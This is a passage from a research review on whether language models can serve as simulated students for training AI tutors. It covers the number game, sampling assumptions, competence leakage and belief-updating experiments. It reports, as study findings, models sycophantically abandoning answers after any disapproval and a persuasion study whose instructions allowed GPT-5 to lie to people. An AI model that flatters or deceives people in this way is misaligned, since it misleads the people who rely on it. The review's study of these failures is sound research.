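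Simple matching may explain part of the improvement. Once the properties are in the prompt, a model could accept only numbers that have every property the examples share. If the only example is 16, no other number qualifies. If the examples are 16 and 4, then 64 qualifies too. The narrowest rule on the list is "powers of 4", which covers 1, 4, 16 and 64, and the model's score for it would rise from 0.40 to 0.86. That looks like the size principle, but the model would have made no assumption about how the program picked its numbers. Matching can't explain all of the improvement, because such a model would favour the narrowest rule from the first example onwards, whereas GPT-4o did so more often as the examples accumulated.

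This remedy is awkward for someone building a simulated student, because one attraction of using a language model was that nobody had to list the possible mistakes. If the model generalises like a person only when the prompt supplies the hypotheses, someone has to write that list.

A model could write the list of candidate rules instead. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Codex, an early OpenAI model, proposed rules for the number game in plain English, which were then weighted using Bayes' rule. With 50 to 100 proposals, this gave a decent fit to people's answers. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian learner, and fits it to human answers. Both methods start from a hand-written likelihood, so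 a developer can at least see the sampling assumption.

### A model that generalises too little

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found the opposite error in o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. They used all 255 sets in the same human data and asked the model about every number from 1 to 100 ten times.

o1-mini differed most from people after a single example. People who see only 15 also accept some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, but o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With more examples, it began to find mathematical rules. By the fourth example, it was about as close to the Bayesian learner as people were.

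To see where the difference came from, Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with several versions of the Bayesian learner. The learner's hypotheses included both mathematical rules and ranges, such as 20 to 30. In the table, 0 means identical answers and 1 means the greatest possible difference.

| Version of the Bayesian learner | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
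| Full version, with no initial preference between rules and ranges | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full version, with that preference fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of each hypothesis, as in weak sampling | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores its prior and uses the hypothesis that best predicts the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version in the last row fits o1-mini best and also explains what happened after one example. The narrowest range that contains 15 is 15 alone, and a program with that rule would produce 15 every time, so no other hypothesis makes the example more likely. A person would normally dismiss "only 15" as an odd rule for a program to have, but a learner that ignores its prior has no reason to, so the size principle leads it to the narrowest possible answer.

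On this reading, o1-mini applies the size principle too strongly. But a model that answered no whenever it was unsure would give much the same answers after one example. A general bias toward answering yes or no can therefore look like a sampling assumption in either experiment.

The human results are also less clear than Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiment suggests. With no initial preference for rules, the version that ignores size was slightly closer to people than the full version (0.33 against 0.36). The full version was closer only after Bazigaran and Sohn fitted its preference for rules, and they didn't report the same adjustment for the version that ignores size. So even these data don't establish how strongly people follow the size principle.

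Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, which generalised less than o1-mini and in less regular ways. Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models, but there seem to be no published number-game results for any language model released in 2026.

The older results still matter for tutoring because developers often use small models as the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* trained its tutor with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, a model closely related to the Llama model in both experiments. A stronger model might behave more like people, or it might apply the size principle more strictly than any pupil would.

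### When another example weakens a conclusion

Suppose someone says that tigers have an unfamiliar property and asks whether all mammals have it. Adding that lions have it too can make the general conclusion less likely, because two examples drawn from mammals in general would be unlikely to both be big cats. Psychologists call this premise non-monotonicity.

Whether it happens depends on the sampling assumption. In this example, there are 20 mammals, four of them big cats, and the hypotheses "all mammals" and "big cats only" start out equally likely. The table gives the learner's belief in "all mammals".

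| Assumption | After the tiger | After the tiger and the lion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong sampling | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Pedagogical sampling | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The lion makes no difference under weak sampling because both hypotheses fit it equally well, but it counts against "all mammals" under strong sampling. Pedagogical sampling gives the lowest figures because a helpful teacher of "all mammals" would normally pair the tiger with something very different, such as a mouse.

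Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested a related effect with 110 people and two OpenAI models (a GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023). They showed two arguments at a time and asked which was stronger. The tiger and lion pair appears only in their discussion. In the arguments they tested, the extra example came from outside the category. For instance, one argument generalized from crows and peacocks to all birds, and the other added rabbits to the examples.

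The rabbit example doesn't contradict the claim about birds, but people found arguments of this kind weaker when they included the extra example. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because people expect the source to be helpful, and a helpful source trying to show that all birds have the property would have no reason to mention rabbits.

GPT-4 agreed with people on such general conclusions about birds and mammals, but showed no clear preference in the vehicle arguments. It did worse when the conclusion was about one particular kind, as in an argument from flies to bees. People thought that an unrelated extra example, such as an orangutan, weakened these arguments, although the effect was not significant for mammals. GPT-4 clearly preferred the longer argument in all three domains, and its written reasoning often included the claim that more examples make a conclusion stronger. Han and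 colleagues picked the best of four prompts for GPT-4, so poor wording probably does not explain this. GPT-3.5 did not show the human pattern for either kind of conclusion.

This is only indirect evidence about sampling assumptions. The older similarity-coverage model predicts the effect of the rabbit without reference to who chose the examples. Adding a rabbit widens the relevant category from birds to animals, and two birds and a rabbit represent animals badly. But in that model, the strength of a conclusion about mammals depends on how similar each mammal is to its nearest example, so adding a lion to a tiger can never weaken the conclusion. The tiger and lion argument would therefore have been the better test.

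Han and colleagues also found a case where GPT-4 fitted the theory better than people did. Diverse examples should support a general conclusion more than similar ones, so a property shared by hippos and hamsters should be more likely to hold for all mammals than one shared by hippos and rhinos. GPT-4 preferred the diverse examples for mammals and birds. The people in the experiment had no significant preference in either case, and for vehicles they leaned towards the similar examples. Even if preferring diverse examples is correct, a simulated student that does so is a poor simulation of pupils who don't.

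More recently, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examined how this type of reasoning develops while a model trains on an invented set of categories. That is a separate question from what the model assumes about the person who chose the examples.

### Choosing examples and learning from them

Language models look much more capable when they are the teacher. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, Qwen3-Next-80B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. In the task, the teacher sees a map of circles joined by lines, with points in each circle. A learner who knows only some of the lines has taken the best route they could find from top to bottom. The teacher sees that route and can reveal one line to the learner.

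In one example, the learner earned 4 points by going through circles 1, 5 and 8. Circle 7 was worth more than circle 8, and a line led to it from circle 5. A learner who had known about that line would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this learner didn't know about it. Revealing it raises the score to 6, while revealing the line from 5 to 9 would not raise it.

A Bayes-optimal teacher makes this inference for every line and reveals the one with the highest expected gain. Harootonian and colleagues compared its choices with those of simpler teachers, such as one that picks the line joining the most valuable circles. The Bayes-optimal teacher best described most models' choices. People varied more, and some relied on the simpler rule.

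This is good evidence that many current models can choose helpful information in a simple setting. It does not show that the same models would learn from a teacher as people do, because the learner in this task is a program that adds the new line to its map and plans again. The program infers nothing from the teacher's choice of that line over the others, whereas a pedagogical learner might conclude that no other single line would have helped more. In Ouyang and Frank's terms, the task required the models to act as $T_1$, the teacher who helps a literal learner, but not to reason like $L_1$, the learner who expects that help.

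The fit may not show that the models reasoned about the learner. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a sophisticated rule linking routes and points to good advice, without representing what the learner knows. They suggest testing this on maps where such a rule would fail.

In their second experiment, some of the models had to mark three lines that the learner probably didn't know before they started teaching. In an earlier study, this exercise had helped people teach better, even after they stopped doing it. The models mostly marked sensible lines, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. If judging the learner correctly doesn't reliably improve a model's teaching, it's risky to assume that skill at teaching will carry over to learning from a teacher.

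A model can also be better at interpreting evidence than at choosing it when there is no pupil. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people and language models first chose what evidence to collect and then drew a conclusion from it. The best models, including GPT-5 mini from August 2025, succeeded about as often as people, roughly 61% of the time. Several reasoning models were at least as good as people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse at choosing evidence. Skill at one task is clearly a poor guide to skill at the other, although which task is harder could be different in teaching.

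### What models infer about the source

The number game has no teacher. In the prompt, the numbers come from a computer program, which doesn't pick 64 instead of 16 to help the learner. A model could follow the size principle perfectly in this game and still treat a teacher's examples as random draws.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of whether the source matters. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both first released in 2024. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour. The first player has easier pictures with the same answers. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player, and can then revise the guess. The prompt describes the number either as advice or as the first player's real answer, which the second player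 has spied on.

Both models moved less towards advice than towards a spied answer. People also move slightly less for advice (34% of the way) than for a spied answer (37%). When Wu and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the models moved much further than people, by more than 60% in three of four cases.

Telling a model where a number came from can change how much the model relies on it. But this experiment tests trust, since the first player may be a rival with a reason to mislead. A deliberate message from a possible rival deserves less weight, whereas a helpful teacher's deliberate choice makes an example more informative. The numbers may also have differed between the two conditions, because another copy of the model played the first player and could choose its advice freely.

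Wu and colleagues also found that language models can be less sensitive to a speaker's motives outside simple settings. In short scenarios about recommendations, which varied the speaker's closeness and payment, the ratings of models without extended reasoning had correlations above 0.9 with people's ratings. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the models' ratings had correlations below 0.2 with the rational model's. A prompt that emphasised intentions and incentives helped. Tutoring dialogues also contain distracting detail, so a model that passes a short test might still ignore the tutor's intentions in a real lesson.

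Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, claim to have adapted this experiment to teaching. They compared a teacher's deliberate correction of a translation with a translation the teacher revealed by accident, and report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their confidence less after the deliberate correction. This result deserves little weight because a correction and an attempted translation differ in the information they contain, as well as in their source. The paper also has raw citation commands in its text and cites research on network connectivity to support claims about teaching.

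Other research on what models infer from missing information has looked at conversation or instructions. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a scenario in which someone asks how Alex's performance was and a friend answers only, "Alex sang a song." The listener may infer that the performance was dull.

In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), two speakers left details out of their instructions equally often, but filling in the missing details was safer with one speaker than the other. Two of the three models tested adjusted their confidence to the speaker. All three correctly identified one speaker as easier to follow, but wrongly attributed this to the other leaving out more information. The models also didn't reliably ask useful questions when they were uncertain.

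No published experiment seems to have tested language models on the teaching version, in which a teacher demonstrates one function of a toy and the model has to judge whether the toy has others. There also seems to be no published language-model version of Shafto and colleagues' teaching games. It is therefore unclear whether language models make the kind of pedagogical inferences people make in these games.

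### Changing only the selection procedure

A direct test would show people and the simulated student the same examples and change only the statement about how someone or something selected them. Shafto and colleagues did something similar in their teaching games, where they told some people that a teacher had chosen the examples and told others that no teacher had. For the earlier categories A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 2, 3, 4}, with 1 as the example, four statements would lead an ideal learner to these beliefs:

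| What the learner hears | Chance of seeing 1 if A is true | Chance of seeing 1 if B is true | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer picked one of the four numbers at random, and it belonged to the category | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| A computer picked a number at random from the category | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| A helpful teacher who knows the category picked the number | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.80 |
| A search engine returned the category's most popular number, and 1 is the most popular of all | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

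Telling the learner only that the choice was "random" would be ambiguous, because the first two procedures are both random but lead to different beliefs. The search engine is a useful comparison because it returns a true member of the category without showing where the category ends. A pupil who searches for "examples of mammals" may see mostly popular animals, and shouldn't conclude that unpopular ones aren't mammals.

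The results to compare are the shifts in belief, for instance from random examples to a teacher's:

$$\text{shift} = P_{\text{teacher}}(A) - P_{\text{random}}(A)$$

Suppose people's average belief in A rises from 0.62 to 0.72 when they hear that a teacher picked the example, while the simulator's rises from 0.75 to 0.76. The simulator is too confident in both conditions, and separately, its answer barely changes when it is told about the teacher. Comparing shifts largely removes the general tendency to say yes or no that confounded the number-game results, as long as the answers aren't too close to 0 or 1.

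Each person should see only one version, since someone who saw two would probably guess the experiment's purpose. Lewis and Frank's combined estimate for a related effect was about half a standard deviation. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time takes about 64 people per condition. Measuring the human shift to within 0.2 standard deviations, which would be more useful for judging a simulator, takes about 190 per condition. The simulator can answer many times from a fresh start, but repeated answers to one prompt don't show whether the wording caused the result. Han and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 depended heavily on superficial details such as the order of the arguments, so the test needs several wordings and orders.

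A further condition could describe a helpful teacher who doesn't know the category. That teacher can't choose examples to point to the right answer, so a learner shouldn't make the usual pedagogical inference. If the simulator's answers shift as much as they do for a teacher who knows the category, the simulator is probably reacting to the word "teacher".

The test should also use the exact prompt and model that will supply the reward. In the number game, the models answered without a persona. Telling a model to play a twelve-year-old, or training it on pupils' records, could change its sampling assumption in either direction. The examples should be new, because the model's training data may describe the well-known experiments.

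The squeaky toy experiment could use the same format. The model could read a short description of a gadget and a demonstration of one of its functions, then estimate how likely the gadget is to do anything else. In one version the teacher finishes the lesson, in another someone calls the teacher away, and in a third the function goes off by accident. Preschoolers explored the toy less after the finished lesson than in the other two cases. If a simulated student gives the same answer in all three cases, the reward won't reflect the false conclusions that real pupils may draw from what a tutor leaves out.

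## Whether simulated learners change their minds as people do

A simulated student might respond to a lesson differently from a person for reasons other than what it assumes about how the examples were chosen. To give a tutor the right reward, it also needs to start with about the same knowledge as the pupil, make the same kinds of mistakes, and change its mind by about as much after an explanation.

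A simulator can match a pupil's starting belief, mistakes, or response to explanations and still get the others wrong. Suppose a pupil gives the correct way to add fractions a probability of 0.3, and a good explanation raises it to 0.6, a belief gain of 0.30. A simulator that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, so good and bad explanations receive nearly the same reward. A simulator that starts at 0.3 but makes different mistakes rewards the tutor for correcting errors the pupil doesn't make. One that starts at 0.3 but jumps to 0.9 after any reply gives the tutor a large reward even when the tutor explains nothing.

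### What the learner knows at the start

Reading tests are a good way to check starting knowledge because the text contains everything the pupil needs. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six language models to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", and gave each simulated pupil the same questions one real pupil had answered.

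They then compared the distributions of scores using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. To see how much groups of real children differ from each other, they split the classes into two halves and measured everything against one half, whose average score was 68.7%.

| Group | Average score | Distance from real pupils |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
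| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

Random guessing came closer to the children than any of the models. Its scores were much too low, but they varied, while the models' scores were bunched near the top.

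To fix this, Balog and Bakken limited what the model could remember. In one version, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, so the model must answer from those facts alone. In another version, the model sees the question first and keeps only two facts. The limits come from research on human working memory and were not tuned on the pupils' answers. With four facts, the distance for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell from 0.713 to 0.086, and its average score came within about three points of the pupils'.

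With a memory limit of four facts, the simulated pupils lose about the right number of marks, but largely on the wrong questions. Balog and Bakken correlated the share of real pupils who answered each question correctly with the share of simulated pupils who did. When they compared one half of the real pupils with the other, the correlation was 0.90. For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite it was 0.29 without a memory limit, 0.30 with a limit of four facts and 0.45 with a limit of two. Random guessing scored 0.41, probably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than questions with several boxes to tick, which the real pupils also found hardest.

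Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement seems to come from having less information rather than from reading as a child does. Balog and Bakken likewise note that their method limits how much the simulated reader retains, but a capable model still chooses the facts and records them accurately. A real ten-year-old may remember an irrelevant detail or get the main point wrong.

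### Which mistakes the learner makes

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* makes the most direct comparison with real tutoring. It uses 1,911 online chats between trained tutors and middle-school pupils working on maths questions. At each point in a chat, the simulator writes the pupil's next message, and the paper compares it with the pupil's real message on seven measures.

The table shows three of the simulators. The first is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained on real pupils' messages. The second is GPT-4.1 told to behave like a student. The third is GPT-4.1 given a summary of how the pupil being simulated behaved in the same chat, which no developer would have in practice. Higher scores are better throughout.

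| What the measure compares | Trained Llama | Prompted GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message, such as an answer or a request for help | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Whether the answer is right or wrong | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Whether a wrong answer contains the same error | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Estimated change in the pupil's knowledge | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meaning | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
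| Wording | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| How well the message leads to the tutor's real reply | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The third row shows the worst result. When a real pupil made a mistake, the trained model made the same one about 5% of the time, and the prompted model about 2%. Even the summary raised this only to 19%. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths checked part of the output and found similar rates of 6%, 4% and 24%. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because a pupil who tried the same question twice might make two different mistakes. But it seems unlikely that pupils are so erratic that 5% is close to the limit.

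Prompted GPT-4.1 appears to do slightly better than the trained model at matching the pupils' right and wrong answers. It does so mostly by answering correctly, as the pupils usually did. The maths results for StudentSim had the same problem. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* gave its simulated student almost the same prompt as GPT-4.1 received here, but used a weaker model.

Of the seven scores, the one for change in knowledge comes closest to measuring learning. Another model estimates how much each message changes the pupil's apparent mastery of each skill, sorts the changes into five equal groups, and checks how far apart the real and simulated groups are. The score of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because a simulator whose messages always fell in the middle group would score 0.70.

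Most of the benefit of training came from imitating pupils' messages. In a second stage, the model wrote several messages for each point in a conversation and was trained to prefer those with higher average scores on the seven measures. This raised the score for message type from 0.67 to 0.68 but lowered the score for matching errors from 0.07 to 0.05. Rewarding a smaller model only for matching errors hardly helped either, probably because it so rarely produced a matching error that there was almost nothing to reward.

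Training made the simulator sound more like a pupil. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words per message, the trained model 2.3, and GPT-4.1 prompted with an example chat 10.9. When one tutor said it was time to enter the answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while another prompted model wrote a polite message saying which option it would choose. But the trained model's style still varied too little from one pupil to the next, whereas some real pupils wrote a lot and others seemed helpless throughout.

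### Competence leakage

A developer can try to keep a simulated pupil's wrong answers from being too good by specifying exactly what the pupil doesn't know. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied such simulators, which teachers use for practice. Each simulated child's profile lists the skills it has mastered, its misconceptions and the limits of its reasoning. Competence leakage occurs when the simulator shows knowledge or skill beyond that profile, for example by borrowing correctly in a subtraction when, according to the profile, it can't.

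Xu and colleagues examined 3,339 messages from simulated children in 130 conversations with teachers. They distinguished two ways the simulator departs from its profile. In knowledge leakage, it uses knowledge or methods it shouldn't have. In metacognition leakage, it identifies its own misconception or learns from the conversation when its profile requires it to stay the same. Knowledge leakage made up 67% of the departures in a subtraction scenario, 55% in a science scenario and 37% in an addition scenario. Metacognition leakage made up 8% to 12%.

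These figures describe how simulators go wrong but don't measure how often, because Xu and colleagues used only conversations in which human annotators had already found at least one departure. In the adding scenario, the two kinds of leakage together account for less than half of the departures, so excessive competence doesn't always explain most of them.

They then took leaks from the subtraction and science scenarios and presented the teacher's last message again to see whether the leak recurred. The table gives the results for GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations.

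| How the model received the teacher's message | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, as a single question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation copied into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| With the earlier conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

So a simulator that stays in character when answering separate questions may not stay in character during a lesson. Four language models judged the replies, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed too much. People also checked about 200 of the clearer cases and agreed with the models on 81% of them. That agreement is high enough to support the large differences in the table but not small ones.

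The two kinds of leakage have different consequences for a reward. A simulated child in a teacher-training exercise may need to keep its misconception however good the explanation is, but a simulated student that never learned would give every tutor a reward of zero. Developers instead need to prevent the student from learning when nobody has explained anything.

### Whether stronger models make better students

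The evidence seems mixed on whether a more capable model makes a better simulated student. On the reading tests, GPT-5.4 was further from real pupils than GPT-4o-mini was, and Gemini-3.7-Flash was further than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Both gaps shrank but remained when Balog and Bakken limited the models to four facts. Xu and colleagues, however, found that more capable models generally leaked less. Their comparison is unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because they picked cases where it had already failed, but that can't explain the differences among the other models.

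Differences in the instructions may explain the disagreement. Balog and Bakken's prompt gave the child's age and left the model to work out what such a child would find hard, while Xu and colleagues' profiles specified the learner's gaps. A stronger model is usually better at following detailed instructions, but when the instructions are vague it may simply answer the question. Neither study varied both the detail of the profile and the strength of the model, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

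More reasoning doesn't reliably help a model simulate a learner. With long reasoning, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions than it did without reasoning, but more in conversations. In the tutoring chats, GPT-5 mini with reasoning predicted the type of message better than the other prompted models, but it matched pupils' errors less than 1% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Thinking longer gives a model more chances to find the right answer, while the role requires it to make a pupil's mistakes.

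Predicting which questions students will find hard is a related skill, and more capable models are better at it only up to a point. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.04 for Llama2-7B to 0.44 for GPT-4.1, but was 0.34 for GPT-5. Averaging each model's predictions over several roles, including a weak and a strong student, raised the correlation to 0.51 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 for GPT-5, although the individual roles were unreliable. The stronger models' predictions also matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results. If that carries over to simulated students, checking one simulated student against another could miss errors they share.

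*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a capable model behave like someone who knows less. It proposes specifying precisely what the simulated student knows, but does not test this solution experimentally. For now, the best evidence favours training on real records over using a larger model. In the tutoring chats, a trained model with 3 billion parameters beat prompted GPT-4.1 on six of the seven measures.

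### How readily the learner gives up a mistake

A child who works out 82 − 25 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 63. Explaining borrowing might correct this, but advice about a different mistake shouldn't, and "try again" probably won't help much. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether simulated students respond to feedback in the same way. They gave seven models a wrong answer, told them to act as the student who had produced it, and then sent one of three replies. One addressed the misconception behind the answer, another a different misconception, and the third only said that the answer was wrong.

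If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the simulator switches to the correct answer after the targeted, misdirected and generic replies, their score is:

$$\text{selective flip score} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

It is 1 for a student who always responds to the right explanation and never to the others, and 0 for a student who responds equally to all of them. On arithmetic problems, three of the models gave these results:

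| Simulated student | Targeted reply | Misdirected reply | Generic reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |

Feedback about the wrong mistake worked almost as well as feedback about the right one. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant barely changed this. Do and colleagues conclude that the models respond to any sign of disapproval by solving the problem again properly. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* also used Llama-3.1-8B as its student.

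Do and colleagues raised the score by as much as 0.56 by training models on examples in which the student changed its answer only after the targeted reply. But another language model had written those examples, following the researchers' idea of how a student should behave. Real children sometimes correct themselves when a teacher just says "try again", especially if the mistake was a slip. The test also gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception that had caused it, so a model had to work that out before it could respond selectively. A score near zero is a serious fault in a simulated student, but no one has shown that a real pupil would score close to 1.

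Human data on attitudes also suggest that prompted models change their stated views too often. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's demographics, personality and initial view. People were much more likely than the models to keep exactly the same view, but when people did change, they moved further than the models did.

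An average can hide these errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On a five-point scale, GPT-5-Mini's final views differed from people's by only 0.01 of a step on average, but its average error for individual people was 0.82 of a step. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong by 0.68 and the smaller Gemini-3-Flash-Preview by 0.64, so here too the stronger model was not clearly better.

All six models failed when they had to guess the person's initial view, and descriptions of demographics and personality had no consistent effect. In tutoring, the results of a short test of what a pupil already believes would therefore probably be far more useful to a simulated pupil than a description such as "a shy twelve-year-old who struggles with maths".

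Language models may also respond to the wrong parts of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view. The models' judgements of which replies had worked agreed with those people only slightly more than chance. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotion.

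### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measures belief during a conversation instead of only before and after it. In its system, PersuasionTrace, a person rates a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues for the other side, usually in four messages, and the person rates the claim again after each one.

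Among 84 people who discussed that claim, Moore and colleagues found two patterns. One group of 44 moved by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The overall average, about 0.23, describes neither group. (The method would have split people into two groups whatever the data, so the division may be less sharp than this suggests.)

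Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements in which the probability of one depends on the others. For each claim, a language model first proposes four related beliefs, such as "short-form feeds reduce attention span", and the links between them. A second model estimates how likely each combination of true and false beliefs is, which supplies the network's probabilities. Each message from the persuader then goes through three steps:

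1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each one, it rates which beliefs the argument concerns, how relevant it is to them, which way it points, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program updates the network.
3. A language model writes the person's reply, based on the new beliefs.

In the second step, the argument's rhetorical force $\phi$ and its relevance $r$ to a belief give a strength $f = \phi r / 3$. The probability $p$ that the argument supports the persuader's side becomes a direction $u = 2(p - 0.5)$, which runs from −1 to 1. The program then multiplies the odds on the belief by:

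$$\text{factor} = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 + f|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, an argument with $f = 0.4$ and $p = 0.9$ has $u = 0.8$, so it multiplies the odds of a belief by 1.32. A belief with a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.57. If the main claim has a probability of 0.8 when that belief is true and 0.3 when it's false, the claim's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.58.

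The network only calculates what follows from the language model's ratings. Its formula doesn't account for which arguments the persuader left out, so this simulated person can't make pedagogical inferences.

Moore and colleagues compared the network with two prompted language models, one of which had the network's structure described in its prompt. Both models started with their assigned belief, so they didn't have to guess it.

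| Test | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with the structure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in replaying a real person's change | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement for a naive persuader | −0.069 | 0.076 | 0.098 | – |

The first row is the main result, but the scores come from a language model, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation with its belief reports and rated how human the person seemed. Real people scored only 80, so the network's 81 shows that GPT-5.4 rated them about the same on average, not that the network's beliefs changed as a person's would. The prompted models scored about 16 points lower, a gap large enough to suggest that something about them looked wrong.

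Replay error is a better test because it uses people's own reports. The simulator starts with a real person's beliefs, and the error is how far its final beliefs and belief changes are from that person's. The differences in replay error between the simulators are tiny and come from a single claim, and Moore and colleagues call them only a "pilot signal".

All three simulators had smaller errors than other people who started with similar beliefs, but a simulator can achieve this by always moving by the average amount, even though people vary. Suppose people are equally likely to move by 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A simulator that always moves by 0.2 is wrong by 0.13 on average, while another person picked at random is wrong by 0.18.

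The naive persuader repeats the same sentence every turn, stating that the claim is true or that it is false. Both prompted models changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved a prompted model's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while the repeated sentence moved it to 0.92. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by how far they moved each simulator. The naive persuader came first with one prompted model and second with the other, ahead of most or all of the leading language models, but it came last with the Bayesian network.

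The network's resistance probably comes largely from its design, since a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority for the first step to rate. The naive persuader wasn't tested on people, so no one knows how much it would change their minds. Still, repeating one sentence seems very unlikely to persuade people better than GPT-5 does.

These big jumps seem to conflict with Pohl and colleagues' finding that models change by less than people do. But their models read three comments once, whereas here a single persuader kept pressing the same point. How much a prompted model overreacts may depend on the form of the conversation. A tutoring session is more like the conversation with the persuader, because one speaker persists.

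The claims in PersuasionTrace are mostly matters of opinion, so it can measure how far people's beliefs move but not belief gain, which requires a correct answer to move towards. The instructions also allowed GPT-5 to lie. A pupil who hears a proof may change their mind very differently from someone hearing arguments against their opinion of social media.

### Giving the simulator a rule for updating

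Another way to control how much a simulated person's beliefs change is to give a language model an equation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. A prosecutor reveals the evidence over three rounds, and a simulated court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty. Unlike a question of opinion about social media, whether the defendant is guilty has a true answer, though we can't always find it in the records.

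The equations come from research on how people depart from Bayes' rule. One of them, by the economist David Grether, raises the prior odds to the power $\alpha$ and the strength of the evidence to the power $\beta$:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid s)}{P(\text{innocent} \mid s)} = \left(\frac{P(s \mid \text{guilty})}{P(s \mid \text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta} \left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

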